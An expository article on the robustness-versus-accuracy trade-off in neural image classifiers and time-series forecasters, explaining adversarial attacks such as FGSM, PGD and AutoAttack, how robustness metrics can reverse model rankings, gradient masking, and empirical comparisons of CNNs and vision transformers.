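# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in neural prediction models

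## Prediction models, adversarial inputs and three claims about a trade-off

A prediction model estimates something unknown from input data. An image classifier uses the pixel values of a picture to assign it a class, such as "truck". A forecaster uses the recent values of a series, such as hourly electricity use, to estimate future values. Most models of both kinds are now neural networks, and their builders usually judge them by their accuracy on test data held back from training. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a network can do very well on such data and still fail on inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately altered. They have written extensively about whether better accuracy makes that failure more likely, or protection against it reduces accuracy, under the name "robustness versus accuracy trade-off".

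Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the true answer. A loss function $L(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The clean error is the expected loss on unaltered data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x), y)\big]$$

For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so the clean error is the share of wrong answers and the clean accuracy is the share of right ones. In forecasting, $y$ is a sequence of future values, and the loss is typically the mean squared or mean absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), places the first task under classification (discrete outputs) and forecasting under regression (continuous outputs).

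### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small change, chosen so that the model predicts wrongly. The attack happens after training and does not change the model. NIST traces early cases to spam filters in 2004, and credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to find such changes efficiently by following a model's gradients, the slopes of its loss with respect to each input value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered the class that GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, assigned to a photograph by changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, attacked a forecasting model, a network they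 had trained to predict a household's power use. Changing its input data lowered its forecast for one hour from 2.10 kW to 0.37 kW.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the attacker's change $\delta$, as measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the biggest change to any single input value, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every value a little. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the standard budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. These budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than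 three times the $\ell_2$ budget. The $\ell_2$ budget also allows a change of 0.5 to one number, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

With images, experimenters can at least aim for a budget at which people see no difference, but they have no such check for a series of meter readings. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) caps both the share of time steps that the attacker may change and the size of the change at each step, and scales the second cap by the variance of the input. Variance has squared units, so the same nominal budget is proportionally larger for a series in watts than for the same series in kilowatts, unless the experimenter standardises the data first.

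The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internals, especially its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can still estimate a gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time and recording how the output changes, or can build the altered input on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks as a test of the worst case.

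Robust error replaces the loss at $x$ with the loss at the worst permitted neighbour of $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form central to the field. The attacker can always choose $\delta = 0$, so robust error can never be lower than clean error. For classifiers, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error exactly into clean error plus the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes.

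### The gradient-sign attack and PGD

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack searches for a bad $\delta$ and the experimenter reports the loss it reached. The cheapest search takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

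$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient describes the loss only near $x$, and over a full step of $\varepsilon$ it may mislead. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The basic iterative method (BIM), which several forecasting papers use, is the same procedure started from the unaltered input, whereas PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

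To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that there could be isolated worse points that such attacks rarely find. The measured robust error is therefore a lower limit on the true one, and a weak attack makes any model look robust. To reduce that risk, RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Bunzel draws on, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

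In forecasting, the attacker does not know the future value $y$ that the formulas require. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* replaces $y$ with the model's own clean forecast and looks for the input change that moves the forecast furthest from it. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of attacks on energy forecasters, also assumes the attacker does not know the true outcome. When the clean forecast replaces $y$, the squared error and its gradient are both zero at $\delta = 0$, so a one-step attack has no direction to follow. The search therefore has to start from a random point nearby.

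### How small changes add up

A linear model shows why changes too small to notice can matter. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 100 input values, each with a weight of 0.1, and an attacker can change each value by at most $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Raising every value by 0.05 adds 0.005 per value to the output, for a total shift of 0.5. If each value instead goes up or down by 0.05 independently and with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. The shift then averages zero, and its standard deviation is $0.005 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.05$, a tenth of the shift the attacker achieves with changes of the same size. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever the output is positive, and an input scores 0.3. Random noise would have to shift the output by six standard deviations to change the answer, but the attacker can change it by lowering every value by 0.05, which brings the score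 to −0.2.

The factor of ten is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with them. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this square-root gap for linear classifiers, with distances measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too sharply. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, which makes the factor near 390, so tests with random noise reveal little about deliberate attacks. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that an attacker confined to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times longer than an unrestricted attacker needs.

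The choice of norm matters even here. Suppose a second model puts a weight of 1 on one input and ignores the other 99. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can shift either model's output by 0.5, but an attacker with the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 can shift the second model's output by only 0.05. Spreading the weights over many inputs therefore makes a model ten times more vulnerable under the $\ell_\infty$ budget and no more vulnerable under the $\ell_2$ budget.

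Real data behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. For such a model, the gradient-sign attack is the exact worst case. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of the separate linear pieces of the network's function, with more crossings along gradient-sign directions than along random ones. That contradicts the assumption that the network is a single linear function around the input. But many pieces with similar slopes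 could still form a nearly linear function, so the arithmetic of many small contributions remains a useful but incomplete guide to networks.

### Convolutional, recurrent and attention models

Three families of network recur in the evidence, and a change to the input spreads through each by a different route.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters, a few pixels or time steps wide, along its input and applies the same weights at every position. A single layer detects only local patterns, and stacked layers combine them into larger ones. An altered input value therefore affects only nearby outputs in the first layer.

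Recurrent networks read a series one step at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a vector that summarises what came before. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell and gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much to keep, add and pass on at each step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly, with fewer gates and no separate cell. A change early in the series can affect the forecast only through the states that follow it.

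Attention models split the input into tokens, such as image patches or segments of a time series. For each token, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average over all tokens, using weights that also depend on the tokens. Altering one token can therefore change both the values being averaged and the weights on the other tokens. Vision transformers (ViTs) classify images this way. Many time-series foundation models also rely on attention. These are large forecasters that developers pretrain on many datasets and then apply to new series without further training.

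### Three claims under one name

Writers use "trade-off" for at least three different claims about such models.

1. The ranking claim: among architectures trained only for accuracy, the more accurate ones are more vulnerable.
2. The cost claim: making a given architecture robust lowers its clean accuracy.
3. The incompatibility claim: on some problems, no predictor of any kind can have both low clean error and low robust error.

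The three claims need different evidence. Testing the ranking claim means attacking a range of ordinary models, while testing the cost claim means training one architecture in two ways. The incompatibility claim needs a proof about a distribution of data. The literature often conflates the three. NIST writes of "an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy", which is the language of incompatibility, but elsewhere in the same document supports this by observing that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust and that robust ones may be less accurate. The related-work section of *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) is more careful, saying that improving robustness "often" lowers accuracy and that the two "can" conflict inherently under certain distributions.

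The ranking claim, that more accurate models are more vulnerable, can be true whether or not robust training lowers clean accuracy, and it can also be false when it does. Suppose, hypothetically, that architecture A has 90% clean and 30% robust accuracy, and architecture B has 95% and 10%. The ranking claim holds for these models, but a training method could still raise both to 60% robust accuracy without changing their clean accuracy. If the two robust scores were swapped and robust training lowered each model's clean accuracy by five points, the ranking claim would be false, because the more accurate model would also be the more robust one.

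Zhang and colleagues (2019) give a one-dimensional example of incompatibility. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The example is artificial in one respect, because an attacker who moves a point into the next stripe also changes its correct label. Researchers who experiment with images choose their attack budgets to avoid this.

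Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a limit of this kind for a less contrived distribution, on which any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The other two claims do not follow from this limit, which constrains only classifiers with very high clean accuracy. A simple classifier reaches 95% on both measures, so a model with 90% clean and 10% robust accuracy could improve on both at once. The limit also allows one model to have 80% clean and 10% robust accuracy and another to have 90% and 40%, so the more accurate model can be the more robust one.

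The inference also fails in the other direction. Tsipras and colleagues point out that robust training can lower accuracy even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, because the models in use may get part of their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can manipulate. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so robust training may also lower a small network's accuracy when it would not lower a larger one's. A ranking of models that were not trained for robustness cannot show what is possible with robust training.

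The claim that robustness reduces accuracy is also a claim about what usually happens. Bunzel compared 186 models trained on adversarial inputs, a method called adversarial training, with ordinary models of the same architecture. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on clean inputs by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. But in an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a network's error on clean inputs from 0.94% to 0.84%.

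The ranking claim, that accuracy reduces robustness, is often confused with the weaker claim that accuracy does not guarantee robustness. One accurate but fragile model is enough to prove the weaker claim, and the logistic regression with 1.6% clean error and 99% error under attack is an example. The ranking claim requires more accurate models to be systematically worse under attack, and for a reason connected with their accuracy rather than with, say, their size or training data. If clean and robust error were unrelated across architectures, the weaker claim would be true and the ranking claim false. Accurate models even have one advantage under attack, because robust error cannot fall below clean error. A classifier that gets 40% of ordinary images wrong gets at least 40% wrong under attack, and only a more accurate one can do better.

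## How the measure of robustness can reverse a ranking

Two researchers can record the same errors from the same attack on the same two models and still disagree about which model is more robust, because they summarise the errors differently. Studies of the claim that more accurate architectures are more vulnerable use several summaries, some of which favour accurate models while others count against them.

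### Error, rise and ratio

Let $E_0$ be a model's clean error and $E_1$ its error under attack. The absolute rise, $E_1 - E_0$, is the part of the error that the attacker added. Relative degradation divides this rise by the clean error:

$$\frac{E_1 - E_0}{E_0} = \frac{E_1}{E_0} - 1$$

The robustness ratio is $E_1/E_0$. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forecasters whose input contains faults instead of attacks. A ratio of 1 means no harm, and the ratio always ranks models in the same order as relative degradation. Zhang and colleagues, who attack time-series foundation models, call relative degradation "Relative Error Deviation" and add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. For attacks that steer the forecast towards a chosen target, they measure both errors against that target and reverse the sign, so that a higher score still means a more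 successful attack. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) converts the ratio into the score $\exp(1 - E_1/E_0)$, capped at 1, where 0 means very vulnerable and 1 means unharmed.

Two invented forecasters show how these measures can disagree:

| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.40 | 0.80 | A |
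| Error under attack | 1.00 | 1.20 | A |
| Absolute rise | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| Relative degradation | 150% | 50% | B |
| Robustness ratio | 2.5 | 1.5 | B |
| Score of Heinrich and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.61 | B |

Forecaster A predicts better both with and without the attack, but the attack increases its error more. A study would therefore rank A as more robust if it compared error under attack, but less robust if it used any of the measures in the last four rows.

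Classifiers raise the same problem. Suppose an attack reduces classifier A's accuracy from 80% to 40% and classifier B's from 60% to 33%. A has the higher robust accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the attack success rate using only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. By this measure, the attack succeeds on 40 of 80 images for A, or 50%, and 27 of 60 for B, or 45%, so B looks more robust. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for the share of all test inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, including those it already got wrong. That rate is 60% for A and 67% for B, so A again looks more robust.

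### Why dividing by clean error counts against accurate models

Suppose a new version of forecaster B lowers its clean error from 0.80 to 0.60 and its error under attack from 1.20 to 1.00. The attack still adds 0.40, but relative degradation rises from 50% to 67% because the rise is divided by a smaller clean error. *TS-Fault* contains a real example. The forecaster N-BEATS has a lower clean error than the attention model FEDformer, a lower error under faults (21.6 against 24.3) and a smaller absolute rise, yet its robustness ratio is worse, at 55 against 23. Zhao and colleagues report both the rise and the ratio for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their own measure can overstate the damage to a model with a very low clean error.

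Division can even produce a trade-off from unrelated numbers. Take a set of models whose clean errors have nothing to do with their errors under attack. The logarithm of the ratio is $\log E_1 - \log E_0$, so the clean error enters it with a minus sign. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations of $\log E_0$ and $\log E_1$ across the models, the correlation between the log clean error and the log ratio is

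$$-\frac{s_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2 + s_1^2}}$$

With equal spreads, the correlation is about −0.71, so accurate models appear strongly inclined to be fragile. If the errors under attack vary five times as widely as the clean errors, the correlation is only −0.20. Anyone who knows both spreads can therefore estimate how much of a reported correlation comes from the division alone.

Attack success rates have the same bias. In an extreme case, a classifier that gives every picture the same label has an attack success rate of zero, because no attack can change its answer. But its robust accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, would be about 0.1%.

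Absolute measures instead favour models with high clean accuracy, because clean errors count towards robust error. At a very small attack budget, ranking models by robust accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by clean accuracy. To reduce this dependence, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, divided the attacked accuracy of 326 image models by their clean accuracy. Another remedy is to attack only the inputs that every model classifies correctly, as Su and colleagues did in a check on 327 of their 1,000 images. All models then start from 100%, but images that even the weakest model gets right are probably easy.

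A relative measure is still the right one for some purposes. Datasets differ in scale and difficulty, and the one with the largest errors would dominate an average of raw errors, so Zhao and colleagues compute the ratio within each dataset before averaging. The ratio also suits a user who has planned around the clean error. For example, if a grid operator holds a reserve of twice the forecaster's clean error, the reserve with forecaster A is 0.80, too little for an attacked error of 1.00, while the reserve with B is 1.60, enough for an attacked error of 1.20. The ratio is useful here because the reserve falls short whenever the attacked error is more than twice the clean error. But an operator who expected the attack would need a reserve of only 1.00 with A, compared with 1.20 with B, so B's lower ratio does not make it the better purchase.

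How a study measures robustness determines what it can show about the ranking of models. A higher ratio for accurate models means they lose a larger share of their performance. To show that they also predict worse than other models, a study must compare the models' errors under attack.

### The smallest successful perturbation

All the measures above depend on a fixed perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change to each input that makes the model wrong. The attack may miss the smallest change, so the distance it finds may be longer than the true minimum. An experimenter can use these distances to plot robust accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at clean accuracy when $\varepsilon = 0$ and falls as the budget grows and the attack succeeds on more inputs.

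Two models' curves of accuracy against attack budget can cross. Classifier A leads B by 20 points without an attack and by 7 points at the budget tested, and B might well lead at twice that budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared rankings across budgets for 30 adversarially trained image classifiers, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Away from the standard $\ell_2$ budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places. Under $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two. However, they observed only one pair whose curves crossed above the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget, which suggests that most of the $\ell_\infty$ reordering happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still strongly affects robust accuracy.

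Their alternative is an index that divides the area under a model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that, on each image, matches whichever model in the pool is hardest to mislead. The index removes the need to choose $\varepsilon$, but a model's score depends on which others are in the pool, and clean accuracy still sets the height at which its curve starts. Reporting results at several budgets is simpler. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

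### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

All of these numbers depend on how well the attack finds harmful inputs. Under gradient masking, a model's gradients mislead the attack even though harmful inputs exist within the budget. Suppose a model rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before using it. It treats both 0.52 and 0.53 as 0.5, so the slope of the loss there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the value from 0.52 to 0.56 makes the model use 0.6 instead of 0.5, so rounding turns a change of 0.04 into a change of 0.1. Here, rounding helps an attacker who tries different values, yet the model appears robust when tested with PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Athalye and colleagues with drawing attention to masking as a reason defences can appear stronger than they are.

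A gradient-free attack can expose misleading gradients. It changes the input, observes the output and keeps the changes that make the prediction worse. Because it uses less information than a white-box attack, it should normally do less damage. If it does more, the gradients may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they attacked the forecaster TimeMoE. On all eight datasets, a black-box attack called SimBA raised the model's error more than PGD, a white-box attack, did. On weather data, SimBA raised the error by 41% and PGD by 4%. They suspect that the model's gating mechanism, which routes each input to a few of its subnetworks, disrupts the gradients.

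An adaptive attack is one the experimenter designs for a particular model. For the rounding model, the experimenter could compute gradients as if the rounding were absent, then test the resulting change to the input on the real model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises Carlini and colleagues' 2019 evaluation checklist, which calls for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged.

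Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to make much of this routine. It fixes the settings of its four attacks in advance, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.
- The same method with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at specific wrong classes. Logits are a classifier's raw class scores.
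- The fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest successful change.
- Square Attack, which alters square patches of the image at random and uses no gradients.

The alternative loss, the difference of logits ratio, guards against a simple form of masking. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but makes it so confident that the cross-entropy gradient practically vanishes. The alternative loss divides one difference between logits by another, so the factor cancels. Su and colleagues met a related problem because the range of the logits differs from model to model. When they required the wrong class to win by a fixed margin in logits, the attack's success rate against one small network fell almost to zero, although that network was among the easiest to mislead.

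According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Those differences are large enough to change a ranking. *Auto-ART* also cites evidence that masking occurs under certain settings in models trained with TRADES, an established form of robust training.

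AutoAttack cannot adapt to an unusual defence or show how far its result lies from the worst case. Scionis and colleagues compared it with ensembles that they selected from a larger pool of attacks, using 13 classifiers not involved in the selection. Their largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 under $\ell_2$ and on 10 under $\ell_\infty$. However, the $\ell_\infty$ differences were small. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under $\ell_\infty$ on an index where 100% means matching the best attack in the pool on every image. It therefore seems adequate for ordinary $\ell_\infty$ tests of image classifiers.

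Implementing the attack correctly may matter more. On a similar index, Cinà and colleagues scored the same self-adjusting PGD attack at 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. They traced such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

### Budgets and reference values in forecasting

AutoAttack succeeds when the predicted class changes, so it can't be applied directly to forecasts. Forecasting researchers have to choose their own attacks, how to scale the budget, and what to measure the error against.

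A budget in standard deviations of the input avoids the problem of units, but it permits larger absolute changes on a volatile series than on a calm one. Heinrich and colleagues also tied their budget to a physical quantity. They allowed a change of 0.15 in standardised wind speed, or about 0.5 metres per second, which alters a common turbine's output by at most 10% of rated power, even at the steepest part of its power curve. A forecast that moves by more than 10% of capacity has therefore changed more than the altered wind speeds justify, and this test does not depend on the clean error. Whatever the scaling, models tested on the same series should face the same change in its original units, even if they normalise their inputs differently.

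An attack can try to push a forecast away from the true future value or from the model's own clean forecast, the one it makes from unaltered inputs. Suppose a model forecasts 10, the true value turns out to be 12, and the permitted input changes can move the forecast anywhere between 9 and 11.5. An attacker who knew the true value would push the forecast down to 9, raising the error from 2 to 3. An attacker who knows only the clean forecast would push it as far from 10 as possible, to 11.5, reducing the error to 0.5. In a mild case of this effect from the results of Zhang and colleagues, the SimBA attack lowered the average error of the forecaster UniTS on US birth counts by about 1%.

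Heinrich and colleagues build the attack with the true future when the attacker has no particular target. This gives the worst case, but it assumes knowledge that no real attacker has. The distance from the clean forecast measures how far an attacker can move the output, but it does not measure accuracy, so a forecaster that always predicts the same number would score perfectly. Relative degradation cannot be calculated against the clean forecast either, because the clean forecast's error against itself is zero and the calculation would mean dividing by zero. An experimenter can combine the two choices by building the attack against the clean forecast and scoring the damage against the true future.

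### What a fair comparison holds equal

A difference in robustness between a convolutional network and an attention model says something about architecture only if the models are alike in other respects. The main ones are these:

- Training data. Hesse and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, were less robust to attack relative to their clean accuracy than transformers trained on the usual ImageNet-1k. Comparing one of the former with a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1k would blame attention for an effect of the data.
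- Augmentation, the random crops, colour shifts and other alterations that developers apply to training inputs. These also change what the model learns to ignore.
- Training recipe, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues gave all the neural networks they trained themselves the same recipe, with at most ten passes. A shared recipe may still suit one architecture better than another, so some experimenters may prefer to give each model equal tuning effort.
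- Model size, since a larger network may be more accurate and differently vulnerable whatever its architecture.
- Input length, or image resolution. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a longer input gives the attacker more values to change by the full amount.
- Attack strength. The budget has to be the same, and the attack has to converge on every model. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 PGD steps because doubling the number did not make the attack more successful. Cinà and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the model, so that an attack with many restarts gains no hidden advantage. Equal effort is still not enough if one model masks its gradients, and each model should then face the strongest attack that anyone has found for it.

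Few researchers have the resources to train every architecture from scratch under these conditions. Hesse and colleagues used public models and, for each question, kept only those available in every configuration they wanted to compare. Someone choosing between released models doesn't need to match them this way, because they will use each model with the data and training it already had. *TS-Fault* mixes the two situations, because most of its models were trained on each dataset before testing but its foundation models were not. Its results can help someone choose among those forecasters, but a gap between the two groups may be due to pretraining, the lack of training on the dataset, or the architecture.

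## Accuracy and robustness across image classifiers

In 2018, Su and colleagues compared 18 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), from AlexNet (2012), with a clean accuracy of 56.9% on ImageNet, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7%. They concluded that better accuracy generally reduces robustness to attacks. After vision transformers appeared in 2020, a second dispute began over whether they withstand attacks better than CNNs.

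### The line through 18 ImageNet networks

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and, for each network, excluded those it misclassified. They then searched for the smallest change to each image that made the network output a randomly chosen wrong class. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm they used an iterated version of FGSM. For the $\ell_2$ norm they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which jointly minimises the size of the change and the margin by which the network scores other classes above the target. On 100 of the images they also computed a score called CLEVER, which uses the steepness of the network's outputs around an image, rather than an attack, to estimate a distance within which no change can alter the predicted class.

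They found a nearly straight line between the size of the change and the logarithm of the clean error. For $\ell_\infty$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, their fit was

$$\text{smallest change found} \approx 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(\text{clean error})$$

On the fitted line, the required $\ell_\infty$ change is 0.038 for AlexNet, about ten steps of an 8-bit pixel value, and 0.011 for NASNet, about three steps. Halving the clean error lowers the required change by 0.02 anywhere on the line. The CLEVER score also falls, but NASNet's score on its fitted line is about half of AlexNet's, while its required $\ell_\infty$ change is less than a third of AlexNet's. The downward trend also appeared in a check on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

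However, the researchers fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, two VGG networks, a 152-layer ResNet, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. They chose these six because they lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the set is both more accurate and more robust. Of any two networks on the frontier, the more accurate must therefore be the less robust. The line would slope downwards even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across the 18 networks, so only its steepness and logarithmic shape are findings.

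The networks off the frontier fit the ranking claim less well. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, has a clean accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but it was among the easiest to mislead and AlexNet was the hardest. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since NASNet has more parameters than AlexNet (89 million against 60 million) and was much easier to mislead. Su and colleagues found that networks in the same family were similarly robust regardless of size, and concluded that architecture matters more than size.

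Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were usually more accurate, and changing their predictions took slightly larger $\ell_\infty$ changes to the image. Among the ResNets, clean accuracy rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. Accuracy and $\ell_\infty$ robustness therefore tended to improve together within a family, and the downward trend comes from differences between families. The families also differ in layout, training and input size, any of which could explain the trend.

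Input size affects the $\ell_2$ results. The researchers divided each $\ell_2$ length by the number of pixels to make networks with different inputs comparable. But when every pixel changes by the same amount, the length grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. A network with four times as many input pixels therefore gets half the score for the same change per pixel, which lowers the score of any accurate network that works at high resolution.

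The iterated attacks succeeded on almost every image for almost every network, so the relation is about how large a change the attacker needs. An attacker who can change pixel values by ten steps can mislead a typical network at either end of the line, and one who will accept any wrong class needs a smaller change. The difference between AlexNet and NASNet matters only for attackers whose allowed change is too small to defeat both. A single gradient-sign step, however, produced the intended class less than 3% of the time, so testing with that step alone would have made all 18 networks appear robust to targeted attacks.

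### Transformers against convolutional networks

Several groups reported in 2021 that vision transformers were harder to attack than CNNs. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on 20 publicly available models, using 1,000 ImageNet images and $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. These are eight of the models, with accuracies in per cent:

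| Model | Type | Clean | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | Transformer | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| Dist-DeiT-B/16 | Transformer | 81.8 | 42.7 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | Transformer on ResNet features | 84.0 | 27.7 | 0.9 |
| Swin-S/4 | Transformer with local attention | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
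| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| VGG16 | CNN | 71.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 |

The transformers have a large advantage over the CNNs in the table, but only at very small budgets. At a budget of 0.001, the plain transformers answer 40% to 60% of images correctly, while the CNNs answer 13% to 17% correctly. That budget is only about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, so an attacker would have to feed the altered values directly into the model, because saving the image as an ordinary file would round the change away. At 0.005, slightly more than one step, ViT-SAM-B/16 gets 8.4% right, every other transformer gets at most 1%, and the CNNs get none. At 0.01, no model gets more than 0.1% right.

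It also does not extend to every model with attention. Swin-S/4, which computes attention within small windows of the image, scores below ResNet50-32x4d and VGG16 at a budget of 0.001. Under 40-step PGD, a weaker attack, it keeps 40.0% at the same budget, so a study that used no stronger attack would have ranked it well above both.

Shao and colleagues found a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when modules were added to a transformer. ViT-B/16-Res has the same transformer as ViT-B/16 but takes its input from a ResNet instead of raw image patches. Its clean accuracy is 8.3 points higher, but its robust accuracy at 0.001 is 12.1 points lower. They found the same pattern in T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring tokens in several stages before the main transformer. T2T-ViT-14 has a clean accuracy of 80.1% and a robust accuracy of 12.9%, compared with 77.6% and 48.1% for the plain ViT-S/16.

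The comparison of ViT-B/16 with ViT-B/16-Res is better evidence than that of ViT-S/16 with T2T-ViT-14, because both ViT-B/16 models have about 87 million parameters and the same pretraining data, while ViT-S/16 was pretrained on a larger image collection and T2T-ViT-14 was not. Higher accuracy did not always come with lower robustness. The larger T2T-ViT-24 beats T2T-ViT-14 on both measures, with 82.2% clean accuracy and 20.8% robust accuracy. ViT-SAM-B/16 also beats ViT-B/16 on both. It has the same architecture, but its training favours weights for which small changes barely raise the loss. Across all 20 models, the correlation between clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 0.001 is about 0.12, so clean accuracy barely predicts which model is more robust.

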